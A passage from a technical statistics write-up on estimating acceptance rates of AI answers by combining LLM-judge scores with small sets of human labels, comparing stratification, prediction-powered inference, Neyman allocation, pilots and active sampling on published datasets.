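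The difference can be substantial when the relation is not straight. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and reviewers accept 10%, 10% and 90% of the answers at those scores. A middling score from this judge really means "probably bad", but the best straight line predicts 37% acceptance there. With 400 labels and a large pool:

| Method | Per-label variance | Effective sample size |
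|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.232 | 400 |
| PPI++ | 0.126 | 740 |
| Stratified human mean, one stratum per score | 0.090 | 1,032 |
| StratPPI, one stratum per score | 0.090 | 1,032 |

StratPPI beats PPI++ by a wide margin in this example, yet its correction contributes nothing.

If scores take many values, each stratum has to hold a band of them, and the correction can use whatever relation between scores and labels remains inside the band. A simple model indicates how much that is. Let the scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let each score be the true probability of acceptance. With $H$ equal bands, the per-label variance of the stratified human mean is

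$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{12H^2}.$$

The first term comes from the uncertainty of individual labels, which neither strata nor corrections can remove. The second comes from differences in score within a band, and the best correction removes all of it. With $H$ bands, the second term is $1/(2H^2+1)$ of the total, so the correction removes a third of the variance with no strata, 11% with two bands, 2% with five and 0.5% with ten.

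Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) reached the same general conclusion for image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They treat the strata, the number of labels in each and the final estimator as separate choices, so that an evaluator can see what each contributes. They show that the difference estimator (PPI with λ = 1) has almost the same variance as the stratified human mean when allocation is proportional, predictions are well calibrated and the strata are fine-grained.

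They also derive the best strata for the stratified human mean. The variance of the labels within a stratum comes partly from the uncertainty in each item's label and partly from differences between the items' expected labels. Only the second part depends on the grouping, so the best strata keep the expected labels within each group as close as possible to the group's average. This is the criterion of k-means clustering, and in practice the evaluator applies k-means to the predictions.

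Fisch et al. and Liu et al. instead use bins with equal numbers of items. The two approaches give similar strata when scores are evenly spread. If most scores are close to 1, bins with equal numbers of items split those high-scoring items into several nearly identical strata and group the more varied remainder together.

Fogliato and colleagues tested their approach by estimating the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on a large set of classification tasks. They used ten strata throughout. Stratified sampling gave about ten times the precision of a simple random sample on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and about five times the precision on pictures of car models. It gave no gain on frames from a simulated 3D environment, because the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

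Strata based on predicted accuracy generally did better than clusters of similar-looking images, and strata based on a stronger model's predictions did better still. This supports stratifying by score rather than by kind of item, but only for the stratified human mean. Grouping by kind helps that estimator only if the accuracy itself differs between groups, and the experiment does not show how much such grouping could improve a correction with separate weights.

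The experiments also show that a poorly calibrated score is safer to use for building strata than for correcting the estimate. Without strata, a full-weight correction based on uncalibrated predictions was substantially worse than the plain human average on some tasks. Strata built from the same predictions, with proportional allocation, never did worse than simple random sampling. A correction depends on the size of each score, while strata depend mostly on the order of the scores, which can be useful even when their values are badly off.

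### Gains from score strata on real data

Fisch and colleagues tested StratPPI on three real datasets, dividing each into ten equal-sized strata by judge score. In each of 1,000 trials, they revealed a small number of human labels, treated the remaining items as unlabelled and computed a 95% interval.

Seahorse contains summaries in several languages. A fine-tuned version of the language model mT5 judged whether the source document supported each of 2,727 summaries from one system. In AttributedQA, a system has to answer a question and cite a document that supports the answer. For this dataset, the researchers had 1,000 human labels and 3,000 scores from a version of the language model T5 fine-tuned to recognise whether one text supports another. The third dataset has 16,743 galaxy images, and the judge was an image classifier that recognises spirals.

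| Dataset | Width reduction with PPI++ | Width reduction with StratPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% |
| Galaxies | 25% | 35% |

The reductions are relative to intervals from human labels alone, and each row gives the largest improvement over PPI++ that Fisch and colleagues report. Because the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the interval width, a 10% reduction in width has the same effect as adding about 23% more labels, and a 20% reduction has the same effect as adding about 56% more.

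The most striking claim for StratPPI is that 300 human labels on Seahorse gave about the same precision as 600 without a judge. Matching 600 labels would take an interval 29% narrower. The 20% reduction in the table would correspond to about 470 labels, so 600 looks like a favourable reading of the results. The claim also rests on a version of StratPPI that gives more labels to strata where the judge's confidence suggests more variation. On the galaxy data, this uneven allocation accounts for about ten percentage points of width reduction, so the strata themselves may have added little there.

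The judges were older models, each fine-tuned for a narrow task. A general-purpose judge from 2026 would probably make different errors, so these percentages are a weak guide to how much stratification would help with one. Fisch and colleagues also ran one test with a prompted language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, which compared answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in conversations from the public site Chatbot Arena. Stratification narrowed the intervals in that test too.

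Liu and colleagues asked how much of such a gain comes from the correction. They used three sets of human preferences between pairs of answers, AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017), with two recent open-weight models, from Mistral and Qwen, as judges. They also used AttributedQA, in which 19 systems each answered the same 1,000 questions, with its released automatic scores. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them at a time and measure each estimate's squared error exactly.

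Dividing the pool into ten score bins, with no correction, clearly reduced squared error. On the preference data, the error was 7% to 62% higher without the bins, depending on the dataset and judge. For some question-answering systems, it was more than twice as high. The benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the scores among the items, so it came from the information in the scores rather than from dividing the pool.

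They then tested the correction under ideal conditions, computing the best possible weight in each bin from the complete set of human labels, which a real evaluator would not have. This reduced squared error by a further 1.00–3.48% on the preference data and 1.46–5.27% on AttributedQA.

Even this small gain is probably partly due to chance. In a stratum of 100 items whose scores were unrelated to their labels, the squared correlation would still average 1/99, or about 1%. The AttributedQA bins have 100 items each, and many of the preference bins are smaller. A weight computed from all the labels benefits from these chance correlations, but an evaluator with a few labels per bin could not exploit them.

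A linear correction might miss a curved relation between the judge's scores and the human labels, so Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that first remap the scores to match the labels. Two of these can fit a curve. The table gives squared error on the preference data divided by that of the stratified human mean with the same bins, so values below 1 favour calibration.

| Score bins per group | Range across datasets, judges and calibration methods |
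|---|---|
| 1 | 0.616–0.965 |
| 5 | 0.979–1.030 |
| 10 | 0.992–1.033 |

Calibration reduced error in every case with a single bin, by up to 38%, but changed almost nothing with ten bins. With one bin, a linear correction did about as well as the flexible methods, with error ratios of 0.618 to 0.946, so the relation between scores and preferences was apparently close to linear.

These results are compatible with the large gains that Fisch and colleagues report for StratPPI, because the two papers use different baselines. Fisch and colleagues compare StratPPI with PPI++ on an unstratified sample, so their gain includes everything that the strata contribute. Liu and colleagues use a stratified human mean as the baseline, so they measure only what the correction adds. For the judge with three scores, StratPPI has 28% lower variance than PPI++ but the same variance as the stratified human mean.

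In their AttributedQA results, with labels for 5% of the items, ten score bins and no correction reduced squared error by 32% to 66% across the 19 systems, which corresponds to intervals 18% to 42% narrower. The 30% reduction in width that Fisch and colleagues report for StratPPI on one AttributedQA system falls inside this range, so the stratified human mean might well have achieved most of it. With ten score strata, an evaluator can usually leave out the correction and lose very little.

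### Strata by task in an audit of AI agents

Stratification by task has been tested less with language-model judges. The R-Judge case study by Martinon and colleagues is a useful example because its strata are ones an evaluator would naturally choose. The 568 conversations fall into five domains: general applications, programming, finance, web use and internet-connected devices. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they revealed 100 expert labels and compared several ways of estimating the share of risky conversations.

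| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.164 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 0.137 | 143 |
| Active sampling | 0.135 | 148 |
| StratPPI, five domains | 0.131 | 157 |

Active sampling selects individual conversations for labelling, with a higher probability where the judge's reported confidence is lower. All four methods had close to nominal coverage at every level from 55% to 95%.

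The judge and a simple correction add the equivalent of 43 labels, and dividing the conversations by domain adds 14 more. The gain from dividing them is modest, but it takes almost no extra work when each conversation already has a domain label.

The study cannot show which parts of the stratified version account for those 14 labels. That version drew a fixed number of conversations from each domain, gave the judge a separate weight in each, and allocated more labels to domains where the judge's verdicts varied more. Martinon and colleagues did not run a stratified human mean, which would have shown how much stratifying by domain helps without the judge, or StratPPI with proportional allocation.

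Stratifying by verdict would probably have been less precise than stratifying by domain. The judge's verdict on R-Judge is either "safe" or "unsafe", and for a two-valued score, stratifying by verdict gives roughly the same precision as PPI++. The judge also reported its confidence in each verdict, which would have allowed finer strata, but the study used confidence only for active sampling.

The domains can help beyond the score only if they carry information that the score lacks. If programming and web conversations with the same verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", are equally likely to be truly risky, then the domain adds nothing once the evaluator has stratified by verdict. The evaluator can check for differences between domains using labels from an earlier audit, but not labels from the current one.

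The best grouping also depends on the estimator. A full-weight correction needs judge errors to be similar within each stratum, while the stratified human mean needs outcomes to be similar, which is the contrast Mozer and colleagues draw with ordinary surveys. A company that plans to apply plain PPI in each stratum might therefore group long answers together because its judge overrates them, even though people accept some and reject others. That grouping could be nearly useless for the stratified human mean.

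### How many strata a budget bears

Each additional band of scores removes less variance than the one before. In the model with evenly spread scores, $H$ bands achieve a share $1 - 1/H^2$ of all that score strata could ever achieve: 75% with two bands, 96% with five and 99% with ten. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their comparison with labels for only 5% of the items. Averaging their results for the stratified human mean gives these squared errors, relative to the same number of labels without score bins:

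| Score bins per group | Preference data | AttributedQA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.469 |

On AttributedQA, with 50 labels per system, five bins achieved 96% of the reduction that ten did. On the preference data, using ten bins instead of five brought no gain on average.

Finer strata can also increase error. HelpSteer3 has four groups of tasks, so using ten score bins per group makes 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of them received only two labels each. With the Qwen judge, squared error was 0.640 times the error without score bins, compared with 0.623 times for five bins per group. A likely reason is that each stratum must get a whole number of labels, and with an average of only 2.5, these numbers can't be closely proportional to the sizes of the strata.

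Every stratum needs at least two labels, so $H$ cannot exceed $n/2$. A trustworthy interval needs far more than two per stratum, because a variance estimated from two labels is extremely unstable. Martinon and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum for intervals based on the normal distribution. By that rule, the company's 400 labels would support eight strata and the 100 labels on R-Judge only two. But the five-domain intervals on R-Judge had good coverage with an average of 20 labels per domain, so the rule is probably stricter than necessary for some data.

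Estimating a separate correction weight for each stratum requires more labels per stratum than estimating the human mean alone. By Mani and colleagues' threshold for normally distributed data, a tuned correction helps only if the squared correlation within the stratum exceeds $1/(n_h-2)$. Narrow strata make this condition harder to meet because they leave fewer labels for estimating the weight and weaker correlation within each stratum.

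In the AttributedQA comparison, dividing 250 labels among ten bins leaves 25 in each, so the squared correlation within a bin would have to exceed 1/23, or about 4.3%, for an estimated weight to reduce error. The best possible weights reduced squared error by 1.46–5.27%, which puts most systems below that threshold. When Liu and colleagues estimated a separate weight in each bin, as StratPPI does, the error was between 0.2% lower and 4.1% higher than with the stratified human mean. On the preference data, where the bins had fewer labels or less remaining correlation, it was 3.2% to 8.9% higher.

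An evaluator who wants both fine strata and a correction can limit this increase in error by using one weight for all the bins in a group. Doing so kept the increase to 1% or less in every configuration and reduced error by 2% or 3% on some AttributedQA systems. Keeping separate weights but restricting them to values between 0 and 1 had a similar effect.

When there are no earlier labels, Liu and colleagues recommend score strata with proportional allocation and the stratified human mean. They suggest five to ten bins, or fewer when the budget is small. The company has reason to depart from this because it expects its judge to be much better on code than on advice. Four strata, one for each combination of task and verdict, would have about 100 labels each and reach the variance of 0.149 without estimating any weights. If the judge gave graded scores, four bands within each task would make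 eight strata of 50 labels. With many kinds of task, the company would have to merge some or use wider bands, because each task adds its own set of strata.

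## Dividing the human labels among the strata

So far the company has bought 200 labels for code and 200 for advice. On code, the judge already predicts most verdicts, so another human label removes little uncertainty. On advice, the judge doesn't help, so all the precision has to come from human labels. The company can make its estimate more precise at no extra cost by moving some labels from code to advice.

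### The allocation with the lowest variance

For a large pool, the variance of the StratPPI estimate is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{w_h^2 V_h}{n_h}, \qquad V_h = \operatorname{Var}_h(Y-\lambda_h f).$$

One more label in stratum $h$ lowers this by about $w_h^2 V_h/n_h^2$. With 200 labels in each of the company's strata, an extra label on advice lowers the variance about five times as much as an extra label on code. The evaluator should keep moving labels until an extra one would be worth the same in every stratum, which happens when $n_h$ is proportional to $w_h\sqrt{V_h}$. Writing $\operatorname{SD}_h$ for $\sqrt{V_h}$,

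$$n_h = n\,\frac{w_h \operatorname{SD}_h}{\sum_j w_j \operatorname{SD}_j}, \qquad \text{with variance}\quad \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_h w_h \operatorname{SD}_h\Bigr)^2.$$

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Fisch and colleagues derive it for StratPPI. With a large pool, the best weights $\lambda_h$ do not depend on the quotas (the number of labels assigned to each stratum), so the evaluator can choose the weights before the quotas.

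In the company's audit, the standard deviation of $Y-\lambda_h f$ is 0.218 on code and 0.5 on advice. Code should get $0.218/0.718$ of the labels, or 121, and advice the other 279. This split lowers the per-label variance from 0.149 to 0.129 and raises the effective sample size from 672 to 776.

The gain over proportional allocation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h\bigl(\operatorname{SD}_h-\overline{\operatorname{SD}}\bigr)^2,$$

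where $\overline{\operatorname{SD}}$ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. Because the differences enter as squares, moderate ones hardly matter. With two equal strata, a standard deviation 1.5 times as large in one as in the other gives a gain of only 4%. If it is three times as large, the gain is 20%.

The standard deviation in the formula is that of whatever the estimator averages, so the best quotas depend on the estimator:

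| Estimator within the two task strata | SD on code | SD on advice | Best quotas (code, advice) | Effective sample size, equal quotas | Effective sample size, best quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified human mean | 0.500 | 0.500 | 200, 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Plain PPI | 0.224 | 0.707 | 96, 304 | 364 | 462 |
| StratPPI | 0.218 | 0.500 | 121, 279 | 672 | 776 |

A company that uses no correction has no reason to favour advice, since human verdicts vary equally in both strata.

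Small mistakes in the quotas cost little, while large ones can cost more than the best quotas gain. If $p_h$ is the share of labels that stratum $h$ gets and $p_h^*$ the best share, the variance exceeds its minimum by a fraction $\sum_h (p_h-p_h^*)^2/p_h$. The small denominator makes it especially costly to give a stratum far too few labels. For StratPPI in the company's audit:

| Labels on code | Labels on advice | Per-label variance | Effective sample size |
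|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.149 | 672 |
| 160 | 240 | 0.134 | 747 |
| 121 | 279 | 0.129 | 776 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.188 | 531 |
| 279 | 121 | 0.224 | 447 |

Moving halfway from equal quotas to the best ones achieves about three-quarters of the possible reduction in variance. Moving too many labels away from code, leaving only 40 there, results in higher variance than equal quotas.

### Treatment effects and student essays

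To estimate a treatment effect from documents that a language model has scored, Mozer and colleagues apply plain PPI in each stratum of each arm $z$ of the trial, then subtract one arm's mean from the other's. The exact variance of this estimate is

$$E\left[\sum_{z}\sum_{h} w_{zh}^2\left(1-\frac{n_{zh}}{N_{zh}}\right)\frac{S_{zh}^2}{n_{zh}}\right] + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau_{\text{full}}).$$

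Here $S_{zh}^2$ is the variance of $Y-f$ in stratum $h$ of arm $z$, and the expectation is over the random assignment of participants to arms. The last term is the variance that would remain if people scored every document. The formula holds without a large-sample approximation because the only randomness is in the assignment and the choice of documents to score.

Since $(1-n_{zh}/N_{zh})/n_{zh}$ equals $1/n_{zh}-1/N_{zh}$, the correction for a finite pool subtracts $1/N_{zh}$, which does not depend on the quotas. Neyman allocation within each arm is therefore still the best choice, as long as no quota exceeds the size of its stratum. If the formula gives 50 labels to a stratum of 30 documents, the evaluator labels all 30 and reapplies the formula to the remaining strata and labels until every quota fits.

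In their simulations, Mozer and colleagues calculated these quotas from the true error variances, so the results are an upper limit on what an evaluator could achieve. Proportional allocation had brought no improvement when the judge's noise differed between strata but its bias did not. In that case, Neyman allocation reduced variance by about 10% to 30% compared with simple random sampling. The reduction was largest when people scored few documents and when the noise variances were furthest apart, at 0.1, 1, 1 and 10 times a common baseline. Across all simulated settings, the 95% intervals under Neyman allocation covered the true value 94.1% to 96.5% of the time.

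The possible gains were much smaller for real essays. Mozer and colleagues used 5,294 essays by first- and second-graders from a trial of a literacy programme called MORE, and 25,996 essays by older students from a collection called PERSUADE, for which they estimated the average score. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored all the essays, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.61 for MORE and 0.67 for PERSUADE. They divided the MORE essays into four strata per trial arm by predicted score, and the PERSUADE essays into eight strata by predicted score and length. They used human scores for 30% of the essays. The table gives the estimated variance as a multiple of the variance when people score every essay.

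| Method | MORE | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores only | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| Plain PPI | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Plain PPI in strata, proportional allocation | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Plain PPI in strata, Neyman allocation | 2.35 | 1.88 |

Stratifying reduced the variance by 16% and 24%. Neyman allocation reduced it by only a further 4% and 3%, even with the true error variances. Each figure comes from a single sample, and the true benefit of Neyman allocation was probably smaller. With the published stratum variances, the formula implies that Neyman allocation reduces the part of the variance due to labelling by about 2% for PERSUADE and less than half a percent for MORE. Neyman allocation depends on the standard deviations of the errors, which in PERSUADE range only from 0.51 to 0.80 across strata, although the variances range from 0.26 to 0.64.

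The gains from stratifying may also look larger than they would with a tuned weight λ, because the comparison kept the judge at full weight. In the MORE control group, the average human score rises by only about half a point for each extra point from the model, and a λ of around 0.5 would correct most of that mismatch without any strata.

Mozer and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, which seems right for strata like theirs, where the judge's errors vary by similar amounts. The company's strata give more reason to depart from it, because the standard deviation of the judge's errors is more than twice as large in one stratum as in the other, but doing so reduces the variance by only 13%.

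### Quotas from the judge's confidence

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the evaluator does not know before buying labels. Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the judge's stated confidence. For each item, the judge gives a probability for every possible human label. Treating those probabilities as correct, the evaluator can calculate how much $Y-\lambda_h f$ should vary in each stratum. For yes/no labels, with the stated probability $p_j$ of acceptance as the judge's score and λ set to 1, the estimate is

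$$\hat\sigma_h^2 = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h} p_j(1-p_j).$$

The quotas are then proportional to $w_h\hat\sigma_h$. A stratum with scores near 0.5 gets many labels, and one with scores near 0 or 1 gets few.

If the company's judge reported 95% confidence in its verdicts on code and 60% on advice, this method would assign 123 labels to code, almost exactly the best number. But the judge reports the same confidence on both, so the method assigns them equal numbers of labels and the effective sample size stays at 672.

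Bad quotas widen the interval but don't make it invalid in large samples. The estimate stays unbiased because it weights strata by $w_h$, not by their share of the labels. The variance estimate uses the actual quotas and the observed variation in the human labels, so the interval widens if the judge's confidence was misleading. Fisch and colleagues' coverage guarantee holds for any allocation that gives every stratum a fixed positive share of the labels. But a stratum with very few labels can produce a poor interval.

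Liu and colleagues tested confidence-based quotas for the stratified human mean, keeping the ten score bins and the estimator fixed. This estimator averages $Y$ itself, so they needed the variance of the labels, which includes both the differences in expected label between items and the uncertainty about each item. For yes/no labels, the two parts add up to $\bar p_h(1-\bar p_h)$, where $\bar p_h$ is the average stated probability in the stratum.

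Preference labels require more care because they allow ties. A judge that puts all its probability on a tie and a judge that splits it equally between a win and a loss both give an average score of 0.5. The label has no variance in the first case and a variance of 0.25 in the second, so Liu and colleagues used the full set of probabilities. For AlpacaFarm, where each label averages several people's votes, they also divided the uncertainty about each item by its number of votes.

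With human labels for a quarter of the items, squared error was lower than under proportional allocation for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On preference data, they ranged only from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase.

The largest reduction was for a system called RTR-2. In its five lowest score bins, people had rejected every answer, so any labels assigned there beyond the required minimum of two were wasted. Because the judge's scores in those bins were low, the allocation correctly moved those labels to bins where the verdicts varied.

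The largest increase came from a system called Post + reranking. The judge gave the answers in its top bin scores of almost 1, which implied that nearly all were good and their labels would hardly vary, so the bin's quota fell from 25 labels to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers, giving a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5 for yes/no labels. With 100 answers in the bin, the cut multiplied the bin's contribution to the variance by more than six.

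A judge can be accurate overall and still cause this problem, since the quotas depend on whether its confidence reveals where human verdicts vary. To examine the role of overconfidence, Liu and colleagues made the stated probabilities more or less extreme, using

$$p_{k,T} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

for each possible label $k$. A temperature $T$ of 0.5 sharpens a probability of 0.8 to 0.94, and a temperature of 2 softens it to 0.67. They recalculated the quotas at both temperatures for 27 combinations of data and judge, including the 19 AttributedQA systems. Sharpening increased squared error in 26 of them, while softening reduced it in 20.

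Softening also moved the quotas closer to proportional allocation in 25 of the 27 cases, so part of its benefit may come from making the quotas less extreme. In one case the error fell even though softening made the judge's average scores less accurate. The 27 cases are not independent tests, because the AttributedQA systems answered the same questions and the preference cases share data.

Another way to moderate the quotas is to allocate a fifth of the labels proportionally and the rest by the judge's confidence. Liu and colleagues included this design as a comparison for their pilot experiments. It had lower squared error than proportional allocation for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, and the increase in error for Post + reranking shrank from 72% to 25%. On the preference data, the change in squared error ranged from an 8% reduction to a 1% increase. None of these quotas depends on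 a human label, so an evaluator can set them all in advance and buy the labels in one round.

The possible improvement also varies widely between datasets. Liu and colleagues used the complete human labels to calculate the best possible quotas for each dataset. These would have reduced squared error by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, by 8% and 11% for the two judges on HelpSteer3, and by 8% to 69% on AttributedQA. When labels vary about equally in every stratum, uneven quotas can reduce the error very little, and badly chosen ones can increase it. Labels from an earlier, similar audit are the best way to find out whether uneven quotas are likely to help.

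### Learning the quotas from a pilot

An evaluator with no earlier labels can use part of the budget for a pilot, measure the variation in each stratum, and then allocate the rest accordingly. The pilot would reveal that the company's judge gives useless verdicts on advice, which its output does not show.

Estimates from a pilot can also be misleading. Suppose the company labels 40 coding answers and 40 advice answers first. The judge disagrees with reviewers on 5% of coding answers, so there is a 13% chance that the 40 coding labels contain no disagreement. The estimated standard deviation of $Y-f$ for coding answers would then be zero, and Neyman's formula, applied literally, would assign the remaining 320 labels to advice. With 40 labels on code and 360 on advice, the effective sample size would be 531.

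Liu and colleagues made their learned quotas less extreme by using the square root of each estimated standard deviation. With the company's true standard deviations and full budget, this rule would assign 159 labels to code and 241 to advice, and would keep about three-quarters of the possible gain.

The evaluator also has to decide how the pilot labels enter the final estimate. Liu and colleagues compared three methods:

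- Completion lets each pilot item count only for itself and uses the later labels to estimate the average of all the other items in the stratum.
- Composite mixes the pilot average with the completion estimate, using weights fixed before the pilot. Under proportional quotas, the result equals the ordinary average of all the labels.
- Pooling takes the ordinary average of all the labels in each stratum, whatever the final quotas are.

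Completion is unbiased because, once the pilot is over, the later labels are a random sample of the remaining items. However, it gives the pilot labels too little weight. In the AttributedQA experiments, the pilot supplied a fifth of the labels, but they received only 5% of the weight because they covered 5% of the answers. Under proportional quotas, this underweighting raised squared error by about 19%. In the company's much larger pool, the 80 pilot labels would have practically no weight.

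The composite estimate is also unbiased and gives the pilot a reasonable fixed weight, 20% in both examples. Pooling makes the fullest use of the labels, but it can be biased when the pilot determines the quotas. For example, an evaluator might label five answers from a large stratum where people accept 90% of answers, then label five more if all five were acceptable and 45 more otherwise. The pilot then makes up half of the final sample when all five were acceptable but only a tenth otherwise, so high pilot results get more weight. The pooled estimate therefore averages 92.4% instead of 90%, even though every label is correct and every item was chosen at random.

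Whether a pilot is worthwhile for the company depends on the method it chooses. The table assumes the best case, in which the pilot gives exactly the right quotas, and leaves out any bias from pooling.

| Design | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| No pilot, equal quotas | 672 |
| Pilot of 80, completion | 621 |
| Pilot of 80, composite | 753 |
| Pilot of 80, pooling | 776 |

With completion, even perfect quotas do not make up for the labels spent on finding them.

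Liu and colleagues found the same order on real data. Under their learned quotas, pooling had lower squared error than one round of proportional sampling for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, composite did for one, and completion did for none. The squared error includes pooling's bias, which reached 1.83 percentage points. But a simpler design, which spread a fifth of the labels proportionally and allocated the rest by the judge's confidence, beat the learned quotas with pooling for all 19 systems. At this budget, the judge's scores were a better guide than the pilot's outcomes, probably because each bin had only about five pilot labels.

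The learned quotas helped when combined with the scores. Liu and colleagues averaged the number of later labels that the two rules assigned to each bin and again pooled all the labels. This average beat the confidence-based design for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median error ratio of 0.926. Averaging the learned quotas with proportional ones beat that design for only eight. The pilot can correct for the judge's misplaced confidence, and the scores limit the error from a noisy pilot.

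There are good reasons to be cautious about adopting this mixture. It improved on the confidence-based design in only one of the eight preference comparisons. On AttributedQA it also depended on pooling. With composite, the same quotas gave 11% to 33% more squared error than the confidence-based design with pooling. The ordinary 95% intervals for the pooled mixture had coverage below 95% for every system.

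Pilots also become impractical as the number of strata grows. With two labels per stratum in each of the two rounds, HelpSteer3's 40 strata need at least 160 labels. Even with a budget of about 500, the pilot had only two or three labels per stratum, and with the Qwen judge, every simulated pilot had at least one stratum with no variation. The learned rule then fell back on quotas proportional to the remaining items, so the pilot never affected the allocation. A pilot makes most sense for an evaluator with a few large strata, a specific reason to expect different error rates and time for a second round of labelling.

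### Selecting items one at a time

Instead of setting a quota for each stratum, an evaluator can give every item its own chance of human review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose a probability $\pi(X_i)$ for each item, label it with that probability, and estimate the mean as

$$\hat\theta_\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(X_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr)\right),$$

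where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labels the item and 0 otherwise. An item with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times when it is reviewed, which makes up for the similar items that are not. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any probabilities above zero. If every item has the same probability $n/N$, the method is essentially plain PPI.

The variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(Y) + E\left[(Y-f(X))^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(X)}-1\right)\right]\right),$$

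so items on which the judge is likely to make large errors should have high probabilities. Zrnic and Candès make $\pi(x)$ proportional to a guess at the size of the error. For yes/no labels they use $2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of a yes. This is the same idea as Neyman allocation, applied to individual items. They report that it can save more than 80% of the labels that a method without a model would need.

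The method has two disadvantages compared with stratification. Its variance depends on the squared error $(Y-f)^2$, so a constant bias in $f$ adds noise, whereas separate corrections in each stratum remove such a bias exactly. The number of labels is also random, so the method meets the budget only on average.

An overconfident judge can cause large errors here too. With 400 labels for 200,000 transcripts, the average probability of review is 1 in 500. If the judge is so confident about one transcript that its probability of review is 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer happens to see it and disagrees, that one label moves the estimate by five percentage points. The robust version of the method, by Li, Zrnic and Candès, uses a pilot to decide how far to move the probabilities back towards equality.

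Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the stratified human mean, using ten score bins, proportional quotas and a budget of 250 labels per AttributedQA system. For the original method, they used the version in GLIDE, which tunes the judge's weight and stops when the budget runs out.

| Method | Systems with lower squared error than the stratified human mean |
|---|---|
| Active inference, capped at the budget | 7 of 19 |
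| Robust active inference | 4 of 19 |

The robust version looked much better against the same procedure with equal probabilities, which it beat for 18 of the 19 systems, so choosing uncertain items helped. But stratifying by the same scores, with proportional quotas, usually worked better and needed no pilot. On the preference data, the robust version was worse than the stratified human mean in all eight comparisons. The capped version was clearly better than that mean in only one, HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, and only after an adjustment for the labels it left unused.

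Differences in label use do not explain the AttributedQA results. The robust version used more than 250 labels in about 48% of runs and the capped version averaged about 245, but adjusting for the actual numbers left the counts at four and seven. The robust version's disadvantage may come partly from its correction, which keeps the judge at full weight.

Combining the approaches did not help much either. Liu and colleagues kept the score bins and their proportional quotas but gave the items within each bin unequal chances of selection, reweighting the labels to keep the estimate unbiased. For an estimator with a full-weight correction, they favoured items on which the judge was uncertain. Across all the datasets, squared error ranged from 5% lower to 16% higher than when averaging human labels from items chosen uniformly within the bins. For an estimator that averages human labels alone,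 they favoured items with large predicted labels, which for yes/no labels are the items with high scores. Squared error then ranged from 5% lower to 2% higher than the same baseline.

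## Intervals and rankings when each stratum holds few labels

Most comparisons so far concern the error of the estimate. A confidence interval also needs an estimate of the variance in each stratum, which can be very poor when the stratum has only a handful of labels. StratPPI's coverage guarantee does not prevent this, because it holds only in the limit as the number of labels in every stratum grows.

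### Variance estimates from a handful of labels

Suppose reviewers would accept 90% of the answers in a stratum, and the company labels five of them. The chance that all five are acceptable is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. If they are, the estimated variance of the labels is zero, as if the company knew the acceptance rate exactly, although the true variance is 0.09.

| Acceptable answers out of five | Probability | Estimated variance |
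|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.30 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.009 | 0.30 or less |

Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average exactly 0.09, so the variance estimate is unbiased. But a single sample of five usually gives an estimate of zero, and otherwise gives one more than twice the true variance. A 95% interval for this stratum alone would contain the true rate only 40% of the time.

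Even with StratPPI's correction, the estimated variance in a stratum can be zero. When all the labels in the stratum agree, their covariance with the judge's scores is zero, so the fitted weight is zero and the correction disappears. If the scores were graded and a nonzero weight were fixed in advance, the estimate would usually be above zero, but it could still be far too small. Even with normally distributed data, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side covers the true value only 70% of the time with two labels and 88% with five.

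Combining strata helps because overestimates of the variance in some strata partly cancel underestimates in others. With normal data and ten equally important strata of two labels each, coverage would be about 92%. This cancelling fails when one poorly sampled stratum contributes most of the variance.

### Why the AttributedQA intervals were too narrow

Liu and colleagues measured this problem on the 19 AttributedQA systems, with 250 labels per system, ten score bins and quotas learned from a pilot. They started with the composite estimate, which gives the pilot labels a weight fixed in advance. Both the estimate and its variance estimate are unbiased, yet the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 84.97% to 92.99% of the time, depending on the system.

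To find the cause, they kept every estimate but replaced its estimated variance with a fixed reference value calculated from the complete human labels. Coverage rose to 93.97–95.20%, so the low coverage came mainly from the interval widths. A few very large variance estimates brought the averages to 0.993 to 1.009 times the reference value, but the medians were only 0.548 to 0.751 times that value, so a typical interval was 13% to 26% too narrow.

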